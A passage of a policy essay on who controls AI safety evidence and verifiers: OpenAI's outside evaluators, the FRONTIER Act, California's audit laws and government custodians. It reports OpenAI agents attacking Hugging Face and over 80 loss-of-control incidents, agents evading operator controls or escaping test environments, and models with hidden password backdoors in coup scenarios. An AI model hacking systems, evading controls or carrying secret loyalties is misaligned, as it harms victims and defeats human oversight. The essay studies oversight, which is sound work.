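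Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all worked closely with outsiders or on the evidence outsiders wanted. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they explain that Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, that Balesni also worked on the inquiry, and that Wang helped lead OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Balesni had also been a founding member of Apollo Research. In the letter, the three say they followed the working norms of the time and deny that they were the source of a leak to the press.

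The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A company can have a strict written policy that its staff routinely ignore while everyone is cooperating, and later start enforcing it. If that happened here, the researchers could have broken the policy while doing what their colleagues considered normal. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the policy, the messages and OpenAI's reasons.

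Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. Whoever was right, if that fear is widespread, few people will say anything awkward to an assessor even with permission, so the rules about approved employees will hardly matter.

Engineers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant whose managers ignored them could go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close the plant. California's SB 53 gives some OpenAI employees a partial equivalent by protecting them if they report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients, so an employee who confides in METR may be taking a bigger risk than one who goes to the government.

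### Who pays the evaluators?

METR can afford to turn down developers' money. CNBC reported that METR announced about $71 million in commitments in August, raised over the previous six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR did not accept payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, and Transluce is not accepting any for its pilot.

Developers still provide some support in kind. OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and provide its devices and workspace. During the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI covered METR's use of AI services worth roughly $400,000 at list prices. This is probably harmless in itself, because METR could have raised the money elsewhere, but only OpenAI could have given METR the transcripts.

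Goodfire, a company, is in a more awkward position. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in favour of its independence, but OpenAI's interest in buying it, and the fact that its work is mainly meant for OpenAI's researchers, make it closer to a contractor than to an inspector.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor's financial independence depends not only on who pays for a particular job, but also on whether an unfavourable report would lose it future business. Donations largely remove the worry about losing income, but not the worry about losing access. Large donors are also another group that voters cannot remove, and they could shape what an evaluator studies without changing its reports.

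### Applying the five questions

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | Nonprofit evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| To whom do they answer? | The member companies | Their own boards and donors, and OpenAI under the agreements |
| What must they show them? | Members see what other members choose to share; the public gets general updates | OpenAI sees reports before publication; the public gets an edited version |
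| Who can overrule them? | Each member decides what it shares | OpenAI can refuse access and seek redactions, but cannot dictate conclusions |
| What can they lose? | The members' money and participation | Access, donations and reputation |
| Can affected outsiders challenge them? | No, and they cannot see what members have shared | They can criticize a published report, but not check most of the evidence |

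The Forum closely resembles the imaginary Evidence Trust. Its members can hold it to account, but the people a dangerous model might harm cannot. The word "custodian" may overstate its role, since the companies already have the data and the Forum mainly provides the rules and channel for sharing it. If that channel gives anyone power, it gives it to the six members acting together.

The organization with the most control over the evaluators is the one they are examining. This creates a stronger bias towards leniency than FINRA's appeals do, because OpenAI can choose not to invite a harsh assessor back, and no equivalent of the SEC can reopen a matter on its own initiative.

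### Who needs whom?

This suggests that evaluators depend on developers far more than they have power over them. OpenAI chooses the assessors, helps set the questions and controls the evidence. None of the published terms lets an assessor delay a training run or a release. If METR withdrew, OpenAI could keep building models, but METR would lose access to information about OpenAI's largest training run to date.

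OpenAI also depends on its assessors. It needs credible ones to show that it is honouring its commitments, and it has few to choose from. If Apollo or METR resigned in public, the company would have to explain the resignation while California is suing it. The state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents of what he calls a loss of control, according to ITPro. Political pressure of this kind may explain why the November terms let assessors disclose their limits when the summer terms did not. It could also make OpenAI more guarded, since anything an assessor publishes may end up in a lawsuit.

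Evaluators could use this leverage more effectively by acting together. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for minimum operating conditions. If the best-known nonprofits all refused work that fell below a common minimum, a developer could no longer get weaker conditions by choosing among them. It could still hire a consulting firm with lower standards, so joint refusal would work only if officials and the public noticed the difference.

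A legal right of access would change the relationship more, because an evaluator that a developer could not turn away would have no reason to soften its findings. Pooled funding, which Anthropic itself favours, would help with the conflict of interest at firms like Accenture, and an outside arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. But each of these changes would also give evaluators more power over developers, and the public would have more reason to ask who corrects the evaluators. An agency that received every unredacted report could begin to do so by checking whether each evaluator's conclusions matched its evidence.

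The Forum could become more accountable without exposing its secrets. It could appoint board members from outside the industry, publish the number of disclosures in each category, and state the terms on which other developers may join. It could also publish the text of the March 2025 agreement, which presumably consists of rules and definitions that would not help an attacker break a model.

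## Would the new AI verification laws make private verifiers answer to the public?

OpenAI's assessors work under contracts that OpenAI can decline to renew. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a legal right to a developer's records and put a federal official in charge of the verifiers. California and Connecticut have already passed laws that rely on similar bodies but make hiring one optional. These laws draw on a theory about why a government should license private regulators instead of doing the work itself.

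### Regulatory markets and private governance

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets* for AI in 2019. Legislators would set the required result, an agency would license private regulators to achieve it, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. For self-driving cars, legislators might set a maximum rate of serious crashes. One private regulator might inspect the software while another relied on test drives, and manufacturers could choose between them. The agency would monitor crash rates and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients' cars exceeded the limit.

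Dean Ball's version, *private governance*, makes joining voluntary. A developer that earned a certificate would be protected from some lawsuits over what customers did with its models. According to AI Frontiers, Ball compares the arrangement to bank supervision, and Fathom turned his idea into model legislation.

Supporters of both versions argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. A private regulator that has to win clients has a reason to develop better and cheaper tests. Hadfield and Clark also rejected pure self-regulation, because it leaves the public no say in what companies must achieve. Their main safeguard is that elected officials set the goal and an agency can put a failing regulator out of business. Ball's safeguard is similar. If a body lost its licence, its clients would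 presumably no longer have valid certificates, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax bodies.

These safeguards only work if the government notices when a verifier fails. With cars, it could count crashes. With frontier models, the most important outcome is a rare catastrophe, and a careless verifier could go many years without one. The agency therefore has to judge the verifier's work some other way.

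### Powers over the verifier

The U.S. House bill, H.R. 9925, partly solves this by having the government examine methods in advance. An applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan describing its tests and metrics, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise on the decision.

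The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on any of six findings. Some concern the IVO's conduct, such as submitting a misleading plan or losing its independence. Another is that the models it verified failed to achieve an acceptable level of risk mitigation. The IVO could defend itself against that finding by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out.

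An IVO would therefore be safer reporting a weakness than ignoring it, which should reduce the temptation to please a client. The same rule could also make IVOs too cautious, since none of the six findings is that an IVO was needlessly strict. An IVO that fears revocation may recommend dozens of corrective actions of little value, just as a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order unnecessary scans.

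Developers would have much less control over what verifiers see. They would have to give their IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They could impose only narrowly tailored security and confidentiality rules, and the IVO would have to describe any important limits in its report. Refusing access could cost up to $1 million a day per violation, and the Attorney General could seek a court order. Transluce, by contrast, can take a dispute with OpenAI only to OpenAI's executives or a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

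An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the government's copy. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether the plan was good enough. If the IVO concluded that new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, it would have to file a supplemental report within seven days.

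The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an IVO's findings. The wording seems to allow a different IVO to carry it out. This may be the most valuable power in the bill, because it would let the government catch a careless verifier before a disaster happens. But each extra assessment would cost money, and the Under Secretary would have to suspect a problem or choose cases at random.

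State attorneys general could opt in to receive the IVOs' reports and their warnings of imminent catastrophe, and could sue developers. This would be a significant check on a federal administration that wanted to suppress a bad finding, since voters elect most state attorneys general and some would always belong to the other party. However, it is unclear how much they would see, because one subsection entitles them to the reports and another to the redacted versions.

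Voters would have only indirect influence over the Under Secretary, who would license the verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill does not provide for Senate confirmation, so senators might never question the appointee. Congress would get annual reports from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any threats to their independence from the industry. GAO could recommend changes but could not remove an IVO or reopen an assessment.

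### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In Hadfield and Clark's theory, elected officials decide what counts as safe enough. The FRONTIER Act leaves much of that decision to the verifier. The Act defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

Suppose two IVOs assessing the same model agree that it would bring benefits worth $20 billion and might contribute to a disaster costing $500 billion. If one puts the chance of the disaster at 2%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the other puts it at 5%, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails, even though both IVOs followed the definition. Too few disasters have happened to show which estimate is right, and the IVOs might also disagree about how to weigh deaths against scientific progress or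 profits.

Such judgements are political as well as technical, because the people who bear the risk may not be those who benefit. A private firm that makes these judgements has more power than one that checks whether a company followed its own procedures. It could influence a release without ordering anything, as the custodian did in the earlier persuasion example, where its choice of test determined how many models officials approved.

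The Under Secretary could limit this discretion. The bill requires regulations within 180 days that set minimum standards for assessments, and those regulations could specify how every IVO must estimate a probability or which risks no benefit can justify. They would go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft and must consider the public's responses. This is the public's best opportunity under the bill to influence the verifiers. If the regulations only repeat the definition, each IVO will apply its own view of acceptable risk.

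### What the public could not see or challenge

Developers would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular IVO report within 30 days. They could redact these reports on much the same grounds as their own, and would again have to justify each redaction. The Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad. The Under Secretary could read the full report and would have 30 days to rule. Journalists and researchers could not ask for this review, though they would be most affected by an excessive redaction.

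The duty to publish covers the regular reports but not the supplemental ones, which would contain the most urgent news. Suppose an IVO approves a developer's safeguards in January and discovers in February that they no longer work. It would have to tell the government within a week, but unless it issued its next regular report early, the public might not learn of the problem until the developer published the July report in August.

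The public might also never learn of a warning that the government rejected. If the Secretary issued an emergency order after an IVO referred an imminent catastrophic risk, Congress would receive a copy within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish any final order. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to announce a decision not to act. Participating state attorneys general would know about the referral, so their role matters more than it first appears.

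Requesting the records under the Freedom of Information Act would not help. Courts already let agencies withhold most commercial information that a company keeps private, as INPO's critics discovered. The bill would exempt the IVOs' reports, summaries and supporting materials from the Act outright, so a requester probably couldn't get them by arguing that their release would do no harm.

The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, except those over death or serious physical injury that an IVO caused through willful misconduct. The definition of willful misconduct comes from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A victim would have to show that the IVO intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification and disregarded an obvious danger. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher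 standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the IVO's documents until the court had considered a motion to dismiss.

For example, an IVO might overlook a log showing that a model had been probing banks' computers. If the model later destroyed $2 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO, whether it had missed the log through carelessness or ignored it deliberately.

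There is a fair argument for some immunity. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and few evaluators could survive a lawsuit on that scale. Without protection, perhaps only firms with nothing to lose would apply for a licence. But the bill could have capped damages or required IVOs to carry insurance, and either would have left them some financial reason to be careful. The bill's daily fines apply to developers, not IVOs, so an IVO that lied in a report would mainly risk losing its licence and being prosecuted under general laws against deceiving the government.

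### The bill's prospects

The July version is unlikely to become law. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats won both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it and might go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner. The new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

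The bill's July text would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws this was meant to displace. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not published the full text by the end of the month.

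This matters for accountability because it determines how many elected bodies can correct a weak verifier. The outline would let a state legislature require a second audit if it thought federal IVOs were too lenient, which the July text would have prevented. The drawback is that a developer may face several audits with different rules. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, so it is a poor guide to the cost of auditing a few frontier developers.

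Even with control of both houses of Congress, Democrats may need President Trump's signature to enact AI legislation. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects pressure for a law on frontier model safety but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

### California's optional audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them is SB 813. The version of that bill that the AI Frontiers essay reported had failed would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. The signed version gives developers less protection. According to Mondaq, if someone sues over harm from an AI model, a developer's IVO audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

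This gives outsiders a way to dispute an audit. A person who sued a developer could argue that the IVO used a weak test or never saw the important records, and might obtain the audit file as evidence. A judge or jury would then decide how much weight to give the audit. However, the developer would be the defendant, and the IVO would mainly risk its reputation. The law also has no effect until somebody has been harmed and sues.

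Hiring an IVO is optional, so a developer that expected a bad result could choose not to hire one. Each IVO would have to report every year to the legislature and to the Government Operations Agency, which runs the scheme. The report would cover the IVO's methods, changes in its governance, and any funding that might affect its independence. It would go directly to elected officials, which is an advantage over the federal bill, but it would describe the IVO more than the models it had examined.

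The companion law, AB 1405, applies to a wider group of auditors, who check whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law. From 1 January 2029 they must register with the agency before they offer or conduct such audits in California. They may not review their own earlier work, or audit a subject they were responsible for at the same company in the previous 12 months. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so investigators could still examine an old audit after an accident. The agency can remove a violator from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general.

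These conflict rules are more specific than the FRONTIER Act's, which leaves most of the detail to regulations, but they mainly concern an auditor's past. Mondaq mentions no waiting period before an auditor can take a job with a developer it has just approved, and the hope of such a job could influence an audit as much as a past job does.

On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some deadlines forward. The agency must now publish the requirements for becoming an IVO by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the auditor registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Either would leave at least a year before registration becomes compulsory. An IVO's first annual report is due no earlier than 12 months after its designation, so legislators will probably not see one before mid-2028.

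The order also required the agency to consider a scheme closer to the federal one. Working with national experts, the agency had to advise the governor's office by 16 November 2026 on whether to place IVOs inside frontier developers and whether IVOs should check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. It also had to consider a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models and wider incident reporting covering losses of control. Mondaq mentions no duty to publish this advice. An IVO inside a developer would learn far more than one that visited occasionally, so the public would have a stronger interest in knowing who had chosen it and what it could reveal.

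### Other states, and a promise without a law

Connecticut's pilot is limited to five IVOs, which makes each one easier for the state's consumer-protection department to watch but harder to replace. Developers that dislike one verifier will have few others to choose from. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

Illinois's SB 315 differs from similar laws in California and New York mainly by requiring independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. This stops developers from avoiding audits because they would rather not know the results, a problem that California's optional scheme does not solve. But the requirement makes auditors accountable only if the state can read their findings and disqualify those who do poor work.

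In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord provides little accountability because it creates neither a legal duty nor a licence. A company that dismissed its auditor after a critical report would break its promise, but the pledge is voluntary, so no agency could penalize it for that alone. The company could still be embarrassed if the public found out, though a confidentiality agreement may prevent the auditor from telling anyone.

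### Developers would choose and pay their verifiers

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own IVOs, the same arrangement that encouraged lenient credit ratings. The FRONTIER Act requires the developer to "retain" an IVO, which in practice means choosing and paying one, though the Act does not specify who pays.

A simple calculation shows why the threat of revocation may not be enough. Suppose an IVO has *n* clients that pay the same fee, and one will leave if it gets a critical report. If the IVO publishes the report, it keeps *n* − 1 clients. If it softens the report, it keeps all *n* unless the government revokes its licence, in which case it loses everything. Calling the chance of revocation *p*, it can expect to keep *n*(1 − *p*) clients. Softening the report pays whenever

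*n*(1 − *p*) > *n* − 1, or *p* < 1/*n*.

An IVO with ten clients would profit from leniency only if its chance of losing its licence was below 10%, while one with two clients would profit at any chance below 50%. Only the very largest developers would have to hire a federal IVO, so many IVOs would have just a few clients. The calculation ignores professional pride and reputation, which would keep some IVOs honest, but it suggests that the government would have to check IVOs with so few clients very often to deter the others.

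The sponsors have not answered this objection directly. The bill's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), praises independent evaluation without discussing who pays for it. The bill offers a partial answer in its rules for the separate auditor that large developers must also hire every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers may pay this auditor, but payment can't depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't repeat these rules for IVOs, although the Under Secretary could impose them by regulation. A fixed fee would stop a developer from paying for a particular conclusion, but the developer could still hire someone else the next year.

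Fathom's model legislation relies on licensing and on competition between IVOs. Competition helps only if customers want rigour. A developer that wants to reassure cautious buyers or insurers may well pay for a demanding verifier, but a developer that only has to satisfy the law has more reason to look for a lenient one.

The legal scholar Timothy Lytton's work on kosher food offers some support for Fathom. American food companies choose and pay the agencies that certify their products as kosher, yet Lytton found the system largely reliable. Observant consumers care deeply about mistakes and tell one another about them. The agencies also watch each other, because an ingredient certified by one often ends up in a product another must certify. AI verifiers have no customers like these. People affected by a dangerous model cannot inspect it, and rival verifiers cannot criticize a confidential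 report they have not seen.

An experiment in India points to a more promising remedy. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were well above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

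The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about catastrophic risk. Still, every part of the package has a possible equivalent for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, the Under Secretary could assign the IVOs, and a second IVO could redo a sample of the work, which the July text already provides for. Assignment would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted, but IVOs could still compete for licences and for more assignments based on their accuracy.

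AI Frontiers prefers to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated a risk, so it would have a reason to examine a model carefully even though the developer paid the premium. This should work well for losses that insurers can afford, but less well for the largest catastrophes, because an insurer that would go bankrupt in a $50 billion disaster has no further financial reason to worry about a $500 billion one. Insurers would also need access to AI safety data, which would make them custodians too.

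### What kind of body would a licensed verifier be?

| Question | Federal IVO under the July bill | California IVO under SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| To whom does it answer? | The Under Secretary, and commercially the developers that hire it | The Government Operations Agency, and commercially the developers that hire it |
| What must it show them? | Its reports and supporting material; the public gets redacted versions of regular reports | An annual account of its methods, governance and funding |
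| Who can overrule it? | The Under Secretary can order a new assessment; the Secretary decides whether to restrict a model | A court can give its audit little weight |
| What can it lose? | Its licence and its clients, but rarely damages | Its designation and its clients |
| Can affected outsiders challenge it? | They can comment on the licensing rules, but cannot appeal an assessment | They can dispute an audit if they sue the developer |

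A California IVO would depend mostly on developers. It has no power to enter a company without the company's consent, and a developer can legally stop using its services. It could gain influence if insurers or large customers began to insist on its audits, but the state would then have helped make its judgements powerful without keeping much authority to correct them.

A federal IVO would be more like an arm of the Commerce Department. The department would approve its methods, could read its files and could end its business, while the Secretary would still decide whether to restrict a model. A court applying the private nondelegation doctrine would probably find the IVO subordinate enough to the department. A federal IVO would add outside experts and a second review, but it would do little for anyone who wants to keep AI safety data away from the government, because Commerce could see everything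 important that the experts found.

The formal arrangement would work only if the department used its powers. An Under Secretary with a small staff might approve whatever method an applicant proposed and accept each report as written. The IVO would then decide how much catastrophic risk was acceptable, even though it depended on the developer to hire it again. It would also be immune from most lawsuits, and the public could not see its evidence.

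For that reason, the department's technical staff matter more than the wording of the licence. They would need to read the supporting evidence, notice when an IVO had asked an easy question, and repeat some of its tests. The NAIC needed its own analysts before it could override private credit ratings, and AI models are harder to assess than bonds. A department with enough experts to supervise the verifiers could also test some of the models itself.

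## Would a government custodian be safer?

If the Commerce Department had enough experts to test models itself, it could also keep the evidence, and nobody would have to worry about who controls the verifiers. The relocation argument depends on the assumption that this would be an improvement because officials, unlike evaluators, answer to voters. Governments have now collected enough AI safety data, both under compulsion and by agreement, to test that assumption at least roughly.

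### What California's subpoenas brought to light

A government can demand evidence that its holders don't want to hand over. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California's elected attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it on 16 November 2026.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial.

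The investigators OpenAI had invited, including METR, could not have asked for that number because they had agreed to a fixed list of questions about the attack, whereas Bonta chose his own questions.

Bonta seems to have received much less of the underlying evidence than METR's team, though, which worked through transcripts of what the agents had done. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to. If Bonta's account is right, the company showed more to outsiders it had chosen than to a prosecutor, as we would expect from the argument from candour. But a judge can order OpenAI to give Bonta the rest, and nobody can do that on METR's behalf.

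A government can also act on what it learns. California wants an injunction, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A different count could produce a much larger sum, but the injunction would probably matter most. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from any frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

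Going to court also forces a government to explain itself. Anyone can read the complaint, OpenAI can contest every claim in it, and a judge will have to give reasons for the outcome. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

California also has a conflict of interest, because it depends on AI companies somewhat as a rating agency depends on issuers. The state attracted $366 billion of venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Attorney General Bonta still sued OpenAI. It may have helped that Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, who has to balance the budget.

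### The federal inquiries

Federal investigators have made less public. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and reportedly plans to question the companies' top executives. At the start of that month, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026), *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Even if the companies hand over everything, the public may see little of it, because federal law exempts such investigative material from freedom of information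 requests.

NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* relays a Reuters report that the FTC also expected to examine METR. This weakens one of the main arguments for private custody, that it keeps evidence out of the government's hands. A confidentiality agreement with a developer does not normally excuse an evaluator from a valid subpoena. An evaluator can ask a court to narrow or block the demand, so private custody makes government access slower and more visible but does not permanently prevent it.

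An agency can use the same power to punish a private body it dislikes. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has been fighting the FTC in the federal appeals court in Washington. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* describes judges asking its lawyer how an FTC investigation and a merger settlement had harmed it. Techdirt, a blog fiercely critical of FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, reported in June 2026 that a federal court had found the agency's investigation of a transgender health nonprofit unconstitutional. Neither case involves AI, but Ferguson also sits on a White House AI task force, and an evaluator that embarrassed a company the White House favoured would have some reason to worry about a subpoena.

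### Voters can't read government files either

Under elected oversight, voters can dismiss a president, who can dismiss a cabinet secretary, who can dismiss the head of an agency. Each needs to know what the one below has done, but when the files are secret, voters know less than any of these officials.

Most legislators may know little more than the public does. In the 2000s the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, under a secret interpretation of an anti-terrorism law. Before Congress voted to renew the law in 2011, the Justice Department wrote a description of the programme for members. The House intelligence committee did not pass it on, so many representatives voted without the chance to read it. Edward Snowden revealed the programme to the public two years later. Officials had authorized the collection and judges on a secret court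 had approved it, so there was formal oversight throughout, but voters could not hold anyone accountable for a programme they did not know about.

Governments also have their own uses for dangerous information. The NSA found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and, according to former officials, used it to spy for more than five years. It reportedly warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, the thieves published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. A private company that had found the same flaw would have had less reason to keep it secret for so long.

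Developers may soon be sending the NSA similar material about AI. In October 2026 three federal bodies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls without anyone telling it to. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices call for developers to share details of these incidents and near misses with the government's AI testing centre and an NSA security centre. The NSA has a legitimate reason to ask, because it defends American networks as well as attacking foreign ones. But an account of how an agent escaped from a test environment also shows how to get past similar defences. The agencies recommend telling the public about incidents as early as feasible "where appropriate", but each developer would decide when disclosure is appropriate.

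### What the American and British institutes receive

The testing centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows a White House order that agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In August 2024, under an earlier name, the centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their major new models before and after release. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and extended the institute's research partnership with Google DeepMind that December.

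These arrangements can give government testers extensive access to a company's systems. OpenAI said in its 2025 account of its work with the two institutes that it gave British testers versions of its models that did not refuse dangerous requests, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and the chain of thought of the model that monitored conversations. The testers used this access to attack OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI says it strengthened those protections as a result.

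But neither institute can compel a developer to cooperate, so a company that dislikes their findings can stop inviting them, as it can with METR. The United States briefly had a stronger rule. In October 2023 President Biden used a law written for defence production to order developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

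No statute sets out what CAISSI must do or publish, which makes it easy to redirect. According to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

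Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. It needs more money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's. Nobody has shown that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if the reports stay unpublished.

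CAISSI still publishes some material. It helped write the October practices, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covered a test of chemistry risks that a private company, Scale AI, developed with the centre. Scale's largest outside shareholder is Meta, which trains frontier models, so a government custodian may still rely on the industry for its tools. But the material that lets outsiders compare one company's model with another's has disappeared, and voters would need it to judge whether the government was being too lenient.

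Congress can question CAISSI's officials and control its budget, and in August it began asking why the reports had stopped. The British institute answers to a minister whom Parliament can question, and the National Audit Office can examine its spending. The Freedom of Information Act also covers the institute, but exemptions for national security and commercial interests would probably keep most of its test results secret. Overseers in both countries can ask questions that no outsider could put to an industry forum, but they still depend heavily on the executive for the answers.

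### When only the executive knows

A more drastic objection is that people in government might use AI to seize power if nobody else understood the systems they had. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove that obstacle.

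Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army or a ministry later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They worry about company executives doing this as well as politicians and generals.

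AI safety data is most directly relevant to secret loyalties and sole access. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model an army uses to direct drones will obey anyone who has a hidden password. If the report goes only to the president's office, someone there could have the flaw fixed or could quietly keep the password. If it also goes to a legislative committee and a second agency, keeping the password becomes much riskier. Or suppose tests show that an unreleased model is extremely good at changing voters' minds. A president who knew this a year before the opposition could use the model in a campaign while no one else knew what to look for.

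Davidson and his co-authors mostly propose spreading knowledge and capability. In their view, developers should be open about what their systems can do, and share the most powerful ones with several independent parties when public release would be unsafe. In their view, governments should also buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup. They recognize that sharing dangerous systems more widely also creates more opportunities for misuse.

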